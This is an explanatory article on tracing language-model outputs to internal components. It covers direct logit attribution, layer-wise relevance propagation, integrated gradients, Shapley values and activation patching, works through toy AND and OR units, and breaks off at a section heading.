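# Tracing a neural network's decisions to its parts, and how this fares as models grow

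## What it means to trace a decision to parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in these steps, and engineers usually don't know what each one does. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Tracing a decision means working backwards from one of these scores to the parts of the network that produced it, and stating how much each part contributed.

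This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a person understands how a network decides when knowing its mechanisms lets them successfully predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Here, a component is any part of the network to which a researcher can assign a share of an output, and an attribution is the number that gives that share. Parts of the input can also receive attributions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines token attribution as giving each piece of the input text a score for its contribution to one prediction. These scores show which words mattered, but not what the network did with them.

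### How a transformer computes its answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a form that suits tracing. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of a running sum at that token's position, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.

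The network alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions, and each has several attention heads. For the current token, a head computes an attention pattern, a set of proportions that add up to 1 across the current and earlier tokens. It mixes information from those tokens in these proportions and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. Programmers usually stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is algebraically the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so a single head can have its own attribution.

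Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of neurons and work on one position at a time. In the notation of *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a neuron has a read vector w and a write vector c. It multiplies w and the incoming state z number by number, sums the products, and applies a non-linear function φ to the sum to get a = φ(w · z). It then adds a times c to the stream. The simplest common choice of φ is ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero.

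After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives that token's raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The vectors w and c are weights, which stay fixed after training, while the number a is an activation, which changes with every token. Similarly, an attention head has fixed matrices and an attention pattern that depends on the text. A neuron's write vector therefore shows what the neuron would add to the stream if it were active, but only the activation shows whether, and how strongly, it was active on a given prompt.

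Researchers divide a network into parts at several levels. The counts below are for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights that is still a standard test subject.

| Level | What it is | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | One attention layer or one MLP layer | 12 of each |
| Expert | One of several alternative MLPs in a layer, of which the model uses only a few for each token | None; some larger models have them |
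| Attention head | One unit that moves information between positions | 144 |
| Neuron | One unit of an MLP layer | 36,864 |
| Feature | A direction or unit that stands for one recognisable pattern, often learned by an auxiliary network | Depends on the auxiliary network |

The first four levels come from the architecture, and the network's computation may not divide along the same lines. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, since single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things. Features are an attempt to divide the network in a way that better matches its computation.

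### Why the last step is easy

If an output equals 2a + 3b − c, with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 2, then the three terms contribute 2, 1.5 and −2, which add up to the output of 1.5. Arithmetic gives these contributions without any theory of attribution. The coefficients 2, 3 and −1 correspond to a network's weights, the values of a, b and c correspond to its activations, and each product is one term's share of the output.

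The last step of a transformer has nearly the same form. The final stream is a sum, and the model computes a logit by multiplying that sum with the token's stored vector u, so the multiplication distributes over the terms:

logit = u · (embedding) + the sum over layers of u · (attention output) + the sum over layers of u · (MLP output)

Each term is the direct contribution of one component, and the procedure is called direct logit attribution. The terms can also be divided further. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits the attention terms by head and then by the span of input text each head drew from, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) goes down to individual neurons.

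Researchers usually apply the procedure to the difference between two logits. Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit has no fixed zero point. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a good model completes with "Mary". The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures only the choice between the two names, because a component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference. Probabilities are a less useful measure, since the same increase of 2 in a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference also rises when the wrong answer merely becomes less likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

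The procedure can give easily readable results. In a model that places digits in a Sudoku-like grid, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found attention heads that each handle one region of the grid. If a digit is already in a head's column, the head lowers that digit's logit for every cell in the column. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a less tidy example. It studied three models, each with three to four billion weights, that learn from a dozen examples in the prompt to label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". The contributions of all heads and MLP layers added up to the answer's logit to within 0.05 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of these scores, and a lead of 2 nats makes one answer about seven times as likely as the other. No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so an answer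 worth 1.3 nats needed at least seven heads.

A complete list of contributions does not settle how many components matter, because contributions can be positive or negative. In the toy sum above, the negative share of −2 is larger in size than the net output of 1.5. Oskin found that across eighteen models the contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net. A single prediction rested on between three thousand and two hundred thousand components when measured against the total of absolute values, but the same attributions gave only dozens when measured against the net. In a model that Oskin trained on the GPT-2 small design, for example, 53 components carried 90 percent of a prediction by the net measure. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a few large positive contributions soon reach 90 percent of a small net while large negative ones are left out of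 the count. An intervention gives better evidence that few components suffice. When Oskin kept eight chosen components at the final position and set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero, the model still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. However, other positions stayed intact, so the eight chosen components could still use results computed there.

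### Two ways in which the sum misleads

Before it computes the logits, a transformer divides the final stream by a measure of the stream's overall size, so a logit is only nearly a sum of independent contributions from the components. Suppose one component writes 3 units in the direction of the answer token and another writes 4 units at a right angle to it. The stream then has length 5, and the normalised logit is 3/5, or 0.6. Direct logit attribution gives 0.6 to the first component and 0 to the second. But without the second component, the length would be 3 and the logit would be 1, so the second component lowers the logit by 0.4 even though its attribution is 0.

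In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by comparing the attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 small with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed the normalisation. The two differed by 49 percent of the true effect on average, with an interval from 30 to 66 percent. When they replaced the normalisation with a fixed scaling and briefly retrained the model, the discrepancy disappeared. Their result is compatible with the close agreement that Gao and Gao report, because contributions can add up almost exactly to the logit even when individual contributions poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

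The other problem is that later components sometimes erase what earlier ones wrote, apparently to free room in the residual stream. If an early head adds 3 to a logit and a later layer removes it, direct logit attribution assigns +3 to the head and −3 to the layer, even though the head's output never affected the answer by that path. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrated such a case in a four-layer transformer.

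### Why the earlier steps are hard

Direct logit attribution covers only what components write into the final stream, but much of the computation happens elsewhere. In the models of Gao and Gao, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence into the stream of the label that follows it. Later heads at the end of the prompt find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them to the output. The middle-layer heads write at other positions, so those writes contribute nothing directly to the answer's logit, even though the answer depends on them. To measure their contribution, a researcher has to trace backwards through the later heads, and the steps in between are not sums.

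The effects of ablating inputs one at a time may not sum to the output, as two small units show. Ablating an input here means replacing its value with zero. Both units have inputs a = b = 1 and an output of 1. The AND unit, a ReLU neuron with a constant of −1, computes max(0, a + b − 1). Ablating either input reduces the output to 0, so each input has an effect of 1, and the effects sum to 2, twice the output they should explain. The OR unit computes min(1, a + b). Ablating either input alone changes nothing because the other suffices, so the effects sum to 0, even though ablating both inputs reduces the output to 0.

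| Unit | Output | Without a | Without b | Without both | Sum of the two single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AND, max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OR, min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Trained models contain both AND and OR patterns. The label-copying heads of Gao and Gao need a match between classes and a separate signal from early layers that some label has occurred twice. Without that signal, they attend to the start of the prompt and favour no label. Heimersheim and Nanda give backup heads as an example of the OR pattern. When researchers ablate a head that copies the right name in the "John and Mary" task, another head that normally does little takes over, usually only in part. In one measurement they cite, backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation would show only 30% of what the original head contributed.

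Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns systematically in GPT-2 small. They sorted the connections between components into AND, OR and additive groups, then removed one or two connections into the same receiving component and measured the change in the model's output. Removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two in AND groups, little damage in OR groups, and much less damage than removing two in additive groups. The sorting itself relied on this kind of intervention, so the single-removal results follow partly from the definitions, and the comparison with double removals is stronger evidence. OR groups almost exclusively joined components with the same function, as expected if they are spare copies, while AND groups tended to join components with different functions. Additive groups contributed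 the most to the output, so methods that treat the network as roughly additive have some chance of working.

### Three choices that every method makes

Assigning shares of an output to parts of a network requires choosing the parts, a baseline and a rule for dividing joint effects. Each choice can change the shares a great deal.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows how the choice of parts can change the explanation of a decision. It traces one token's lead of 4.31 logits over another to contributions that add up to within 0.04 of that figure. At the level of layers, the final layer contributes only 0.7, which suggests that little happened there. Dividing that layer into features shows that those for verifying and checking contribute 3.5, but other features cancel most of it.

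The baseline is the value that stands for a component's absence. With a baseline of 0.5 instead of zero, replacing one input of the AND unit lowers its output from 1 to 0.5, so the two inputs' effects sum to 1. The OR unit still outputs 1 when both inputs drop to 0.5, so there is no change in output to attribute to them. Heimersheim and Nanda regard a component's average activation as a slightly more principled baseline than zero, which has no special meaning inside a network. In most situations they prefer activation patching, which takes the replacement value from a run on another input, so the attribution concerns the difference between two particular prompts.

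The remaining choice is how to divide credit for joint effects. Suppose a researcher starts with both inputs absent and restores them one at a time. The last input restored gets all the credit in the AND unit, and the first gets it all in the OR unit. Averaging over both orders gives each input 0.5 in either unit. This rule satisfies conservation, which means that the attributions add up to the output being explained. But it gives the two units identical attributions, even though losing one input eliminates the AND unit's output and leaves the OR unit's output unchanged. Other methods pass credit backwards from the output, using gradients (the local slopes of the computation) or rules that divide each unit's credit among its inputs, and they also have to determine how to divide credit at such units.

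How far this kind of tracing can go depends on whether its methods still work as models grow, and on whether researchers can learn anything about a network without running it. Ablating every neuron of GPT-2 small separately takes 36,864 runs for a single prompt. Ablating every pair, the minimum needed to expose an OR unit, takes about 680 million. Elhage and colleagues were able to study a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers without running it, by multiplying its weights out into tables that link tokens directly to tokens. A single such table has about 2.5 billion entries. In a deep network with MLP layers, the activations determine which weights matter on a given input, and it is much less clear what the weights alone can reveal.

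## Passing credit backwards from output to input

Direct logit attribution divides a score only among the components that write to the final residual stream. To reach the components that influenced those writes, and eventually the input, a method has to divide each share again, layer by layer. The available methods differ mainly in how they treat a unit whose inputs act jointly. Most of them can be distinguished by how they treat the AND unit, max(0, a + b − 1), and the OR unit, min(1, a + b), when a = b = 1 and both units output 1.

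### Gradient times input

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is a local slope: how fast the output changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Standard software computes it for every input and every activation in one backward pass, multiplying local slopes together on the way down. Gradient times input then multiplies each slope by the value of the input:

attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

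For a plain weighted sum, this gives exactly the terms of the sum. The slope alone would not, because it measures what could change the output rather than what produced it. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a classifier's score for "scooter". The slopes were large on an empty stretch of street, where adding motorbike-like shapes would raise the score, even though the empty street was no evidence of a scooter.

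At a = b = 1, the AND unit has a slope of 1 in each input, so the attributions sum to 2, twice the output. The OR unit has reached its ceiling, so its slopes and attributions are zero. Conservation therefore fails. Ablating one input at a time gave the same figures, since both procedures vary one input while holding the other at 1. In a ReLU network without constants, doubling every input doubles the output, and the attributions add up to the output. The −1 in the AND unit breaks that proportionality.

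Depth also makes the attributions noisy. In a deep network, the slope is a product of many factors that change abruptly whenever a neuron switches on or off, so two nearly identical inputs can have very different slopes. Researchers call this gradient shattering.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In 2015 Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*. LRP starts by assigning the output an amount of credit, called relevance, equal to its score. It then moves the relevance down one layer at a time. Suppose neuron k holds relevance Rₖ. Each lower neuron j contributed its activation times the connecting weight, zⱼₖ = xⱼwⱼₖ, to the total input zₖ. The basic rule divides Rₖ in proportion to those contributions:

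Rⱼ = sum over k of (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

The total zₖ includes the neuron's bias, a constant that training sets along with the other weights. The activation function, such as ReLU, has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this step the identity rule. Every neuron distributes as much relevance as it received, so relevance is conserved at each step if the bias counts as a recipient.

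In a ReLU network, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input. Suppose an active neuron's relevance is its activation times some factor, Rₖ = xₖcₖ. Because the neuron is active, xₖ equals zₖ and cancels with the zₖ that the rule divides by. This leaves Rⱼ = xⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ, where the sum is the same one that passes a gradient back from one layer to the next. The rule therefore gives each of the AND unit's inputs a credit of 1. The bias receives −1, so the credits add up to the output of 1 only if the bias is included.

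*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to treat a bias: let it keep its share of the credit as if it were an extra neuron, spread its share equally over the inputs, or exclude it. The choice matters even for one neuron. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1, the bias contributes −2, and the output is 2. The inputs receive credits of 3 and 1 if the bias keeps its share, but 2 and 0 if that share is spread equally.

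| Treatment of the bias | Credit to the first input | Credit to the second input | Credit to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its share | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| The inputs split its share equally | 2 | 0 | – |
| The division leaves it out | 1.5 | 0.5 | – |

In the AND unit, whose inputs are equal, the last two treatments both give 0.5 each.

The credit LRP assigns depends on how a network implements a function, as well as on the function itself. The OR unit takes two ReLU neurons, because min(1, a + b) equals max(0, a + b) − max(0, a + b − 1) when the inputs aren't negative. At a = b = 1 the two neurons output 2 and 1, so they receive relevance of 2 and −1. If the bias keeps its share, each input receives +1 through the first neuron and −1 through the second, which cancel, and the bias gets all the credit for the output. If the division leaves the bias out, the second neuron passes back −0.5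 to each input, and each input ends with 0.5. The same unit can also be written as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). Its only neuron is inactive at a = b = 1, so the output is just the constant 1, and a rule that leaves constants out has nothing to divide.

The basic rule is also unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 5 and −4.9 and holds relevance of 1, dividing by the total of 0.1 produces credits of 50 and −49. Two variants reduce this:

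- The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 0.4 the credits are 10 and −9.8, and the remaining 0.8 of relevance disappears. The rule gives up some conservation to suppress neurons whose inputs mostly contradict each other.
- The gamma rule increases positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing. With γ = 1 the contributions become 10 and −4.9, and the credits are about 1.96 and −0.96. Conservation survives, and as γ grows the rule approaches one that credits only positive contributions.

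*Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, published by Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2017, described the original rules as mainly heuristic and supplied a derivation. A Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus the slope there times the distance from that point. Explaining a whole network this way requires a reference input where the score is zero, but in large networks the nearest such image often looks identical to the original, so the difference explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands each neuron separately. It treats neuron j's relevance as its activation times a constant cⱼ, and gives input i the credit (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)wᵢⱼcⱼ, where x̃ᵢ is the reference value and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting the input to the neuron.

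Choosing an LRP rule then amounts to choosing a baseline for each neuron. Samek, Arras and colleagues show in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a baseline at the origin gives the basic rule and one nearer the actual activations gives the epsilon rule. The gamma rule comes from a baseline found by reducing the positively contributing inputs faster than the others until the neuron is about to switch off. The derivation assumes that cⱼ stays constant as the activations change. In fact cⱼ depends on the activations, and the chapter argues only that two nested sums weaken this dependence.

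The formal properties do not settle the choice either. Montavon and colleagues require credits to add up to the score and never be negative, but they point out that two absurd explanations meet both conditions. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns it all to the first pixel. Their guarantees for a single layer also require biases at or below zero, because a positive bias can activate a neuron without any input, as the constant in the second OR circuit does.

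Samek, Arras and colleagues compared methods on a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric objects. For every question, they recorded the three words each method ranked as most relevant. On questions about whether two objects had the same shape, "shape" was the most common word for both LRP (5,534 times) and a method that deletes one word at a time (3,001 times). For gradient times input, the most common words were "object", "the" and "thing". This suggests that LRP reduces noise, but the comparison tests whether an explanation matches what people expect, and a network can reach the right answer in a way they don't expect.

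### Comparing with an explicit baseline

LRP with the basic rule explains the whole score, while other methods explain the difference between the score on the actual input and the score on a chosen baseline, such as a black image or an empty text.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje presented in 2017, runs the network on both inputs and records how much each activation differs between them. Its simplest rule replaces a neuron's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its total input. Between a = b = 0 and a = b = 1, the AND unit's total input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio is 0.5, so a and b each get 0.5. The OR unit's total input also rises by 2 and its output by 1, so a and b again get 0.5 each. Unlike the gradient, which uses only the slope at a = b = 1, the ratio reflects the whole change.

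Integrated gradients keep the slopes but measure them along the entire route. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of input i, for an actual input x and a baseline x′, as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, all inputs move in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. In the AND unit, each slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so the average is 0.5. In the OR unit, each slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is also 0.5. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at several points along the path, which needs one backward pass per point.

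The definition follows from requirements called axioms. If changing one input from its baseline value changes the output, that input must receive some credit. Gradient times input violates this when a unit has reached its maximum output. Two networks that compute the same function must also receive the same attributions (implementation invariance). Conservation holds because the changes in output along the route add up to the difference in output between its two ends. Other routes would also satisfy these requirements, but the straight line has the advantage of treating interchangeable inputs alike.

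Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they extend the method that gave each input 0.5 in the AND and OR units, averaging over two orders, to any number of inputs. Each input is credited with the average change in the output when it is restored from its baseline value, taken over all possible orders of restoring the inputs. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets to evaluate, so in practice people use approximations. The best-known family of these is SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

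Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. For the function a · b² at a = b = 1 with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give a third of the credit to a and two-thirds to b, because the output is more sensitive to b along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give half to each, because they depend only on the output when each input is present or absent.

| Method | AND: credit to a and b | OR: credit to a and b | Do the inputs' credits sum to 1? |
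|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | No |
| Basic LRP, bias keeps its share | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | No, the bias has the rest |
| Basic LRP, bias left out | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 in the two-neuron circuit | Yes |
| DeepLIFT from zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |
| Shapley values from zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

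The methods that satisfy conservation can't distinguish a unit that needs both inputs (AND) from one that needs either (OR), though some methods that violate conservation can. A baseline of 0.5 separates the units again, because it leaves no credit to divide between the OR unit's inputs.

### What transformers required

The early rules suited networks made of weighted sums and ReLU. A transformer also normalises the residual stream by dividing it by its size, turns attention scores into proportions with a softmax, and multiplies activations by other activations. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers were unreliable.

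Gradient times input fails completely when the stream is normalised. In the example of a stream with components of 3 and 4 at right angles, doubling both leaves the normalised logit at 0.6, so the attributions, +0.384 and −0.384, must sum to zero. *XAI for Transformers* proposed treating the divisor, here 5, as a fixed number, which gives attributions of 0.6 and 0. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same rule from deep Taylor decomposition with a reference at zero. The rule restores conservation, but like direct logit attribution, it gives the second component no credit for lowering the logit.

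Multiplication had already caused trouble in LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing sequences, where one activation (the gate) scales another (the signal). Samek, Arras and colleagues describe three rules for dividing credit in such a product. One gives all the credit to the signal, another divides it in proportion to the two values, and the half rule gives each factor half. The first rule clearly worked best in their comparisons on common LSTMs.

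In an attention head, the factors are the attention proportions, A, and the value vectors, V, which hold the information the head copies from each token. Suppose a head puts 0.75 of its attention on a token whose value is 4 and 0.25 on a token whose value is 8. Its output is 3 + 2 = 5. The variant from *XAI for Transformers*, usually called CP-LRP, treats A as fixed and gives the two values credit of 3 and 2. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, applies the half rule, so the first token's proportion and value get 1.5 each and the second token's get 1 each. It then traces the proportions' credit back to the scores that produced them, so it can explain why the head attended where it did as well as what it copied. The half rule is also justified by Shapley values, since each factor in a product of N factors has a Shapley value of exactly 1/N of the output when the baseline is zero.

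For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a local linear approximation. If sᵢ is the proportion that comes from score xᵢ, and the proportions hold relevance Rⱼ, then score i receives

xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · sum of all Rⱼ)

Softmax turns equal scores of zero into equal proportions, so Achtibat and colleagues treat it as having a hidden bias that absorbs some relevance. Their rule assigns no relevance to two scores of 0. But adding the same amount to both scores can change their relevance, even though the proportions stay the same. If both scores are 1, the proportions are still 0.5 each, but when the first proportion has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the rule assigns the scores +0.5 and −0.5.

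In software, this takes little more than an ordinary backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes epsilon-rule relevance as the input times a modified gradient, in which a few local slopes differ from the true ones. The same pass also assigns relevance to every neuron it passes through. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads by stopping the propagation at the layer of interest. RelP later used such rules to estimate the effects of intervening on internal components.

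To test the attributions, Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens with a baseline value, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant. If the ranking is good, the prediction collapses quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so a larger area between the two prediction curves is better. They also had models answer questions about a passage and measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer.

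| Method | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia: area | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews: area | Mixtral 8x7b: top token in answer | Flan-T5-XL: top token in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 | 68% | 10% |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP is largest in Mixtral, which uses another softmax to route each token to a few alternative MLPs. In a vision transformer, the gamma rule mattered far more than the attention rules. It raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the same rule scored 6.19. SHAP scored 4.71 on the vision transformer, but the researchers didn't run it on the larger language models because of the computation required.

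The scores test only input tokens, but Achtibat and colleagues also give an example involving internal neurons. In Phi-1.5, a language model from Microsoft, AttnLRP ranked one neuron in layer 17 as prominent when the model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". The sentences that activated this neuron most strongly were about cold. When the researchers switched the neuron off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Amplifying the second neuron might have produced much of that change alone, so the example shows more about whether the model can be steered than about what the first neuron does.

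A year later, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that the half rule violates implementation invariance. Their example is the product x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4. A network can multiply x₁ and x₂ first, or x₂ and x₃ first. Both orders compute the same function, but repeated halving swaps the credits of x₁ and x₃.

| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
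|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input, or gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Half rule on (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half rule on x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

They found the same fault in a small digit classifier with softmax-free attention. Two versions of the classifier had the same weights and differed only in the order of two multiplications. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, when it should have been 1. Their correlations with the effect of removing single pixels were only 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both versions, as the axiom requires, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removal, so attributions can satisfy the axiom and still predict the effect of an intervention poorly.

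In BERT, a language model with a real softmax, the same researchers masked one word at a time and compared the resulting changes with the attributions. On short film-review sentences, CP-LRP's correlation with these changes was 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On full reviews, the two LRP variants were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. You et al. attribute the error partly to the softmax rule. When scores are large but similar, the local slope is a poor predictor of what happens if one of them is removed. Switching off the softmax rule in middle and later layers helped most.

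These results only partly overturn the earlier ranking. On the short sentences, AttnLRP still came out slightly ahead when the test removed words cumulatively, by 0.83 to 0.79, but CP-LRP led that test on full reviews. Removing single words is also a weak test when two words can replace each other, because both then appear unimportant, as with the OR unit. Which variant is better therefore depends on the model and on what the user wants the numbers to predict.

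### Objections to the whole approach

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). An explanation of a trained network should change if what the network learned is destroyed. To test this, they replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In another test they trained networks on randomly assigned labels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, produced almost the same heatmap after they randomised the higher layers. Plain gradients changed, as they should. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between by some measures, because multiplying by the pixel values copies the outline of the picture into the heatmap whatever the network has learned.

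Binder, Weber and colleagues replied in 2023 that the test can't rank methods. Heatmaps of pure noise do well in it because they never resemble the original. Randomising upper layers also leaves the activations below intact, so a neuron with a large activation will probably still contribute strongly to the randomised network's output, and the heatmaps should then show some resemblance. This limits what can be concluded from a good score, but it doesn't justify guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly changed with the decision they were meant to explain.

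Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found a mechanism behind such failures in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). A rule that passes back only positive credit multiplies the credits at each layer by a table of non-negative numbers, and a long series of such multiplications tends towards the same pattern regardless of where it started. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70 percent of its credit to the first neuron below and 30 percent to the second, while the second passes them 40 and 60 percent. If one explanation starts with all the credit on the first neuron and another with all of it on the second, five layers down both divide it about 57 to 43, differing by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The heatmap then shows what the lower layers respond to in the image but no longer distinguishes one answer from another.

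To measure this in image networks, the researchers sent pairs of random credit vectors backwards and recorded how quickly their directions converged. The methods affected included guided backpropagation, the positive-only form of LRP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which uses that form, but not DeepLIFT. The argument also does not apply to gradient times input or the basic LRP rule, because negative weights keep different starting vectors from converging. The main defence of LRP is therefore that only particular rules have this fault. In language models, AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions. Its vision results rely on the gamma rule, so the risk there grows with γ, and Achtibat and colleagues describe adjusting γ as crucial.

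The broadest objection is to conservation itself. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) treat an attribution as evidence in a hypothesis test. A user must use it to decide between two claims about the model, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk of default. They prove that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, the user can do no better than random guessing if the attribution method satisfies conservation and is linear. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

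A model with one input shows why. Let f(x) = x, and let g rise from 0 three times as fast until x = 0.5, then fall steadily to 1 at x = 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so conservation forces an attribution of 1 for each. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g. The attribution accounts for the whole change in output from the baseline, while the user wanted to know how the output changes near the actual input. The plain gradient gives the right answers, +1 and −1, because it doesn't have to sum to the total change in output. The example doesn't rely on linearity, so it also applies to DeepLIFT and to any form of LRP that assigns the whole output to the inputs.

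Bilodeau and colleagues found the same limitation in experiments with neural networks on real data, which weakens the defence that the theorem describes what may happen in a flexible class of models and not what usually happens in trained ones. A better defence is that conserving attributions divide the difference between this output and the baseline output. They remain a valid account of that difference, but it is a mistake to read them as forecasts of what a change would do. For such forecasts, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on altered inputs. The paper proves that this brute-force procedure can outperform both SHAP and integrated gradients.

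## Testing a part's contribution by changing it

A backward pass estimates how much each component contributed to an output. Researchers check the estimate by changing the component while the network runs and observing how the output changes. This intervention needs no rule for dividing credit, because the network itself computes the effect. But the result depends on what replaces the component's activation and on whether other components can compensate.

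### What to put in a component's place

Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zero, mean ablation replaces it with an average over reference prompts, and activation patching (also called resample ablation) replaces it with the value from another prompt. For example, if a head's output in some direction is 12 when the answer is "Mary", averages 10 over similar prompts, and is 8 on a prompt with the names swapped, the three methods would replace the 12 with 0, 10 and 8 respectively.

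| Intervention | New value | Change | What it shows if the output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −12 | The model needs something from this component, perhaps only the part that never varies |
| Mean ablation | 10 | −2 | The model uses what distinguishes this prompt from the reference prompts |
| Activation patching | 8 | −4 | The component carries part of the difference between the two prompts |

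The constant part of a component's output can matter, because later components may rely on it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this is one reason zero ablation gave them noisy results. Mean ablation removes the information that varies, such as which name a head copies, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it copies a name.

### Removing and restoring

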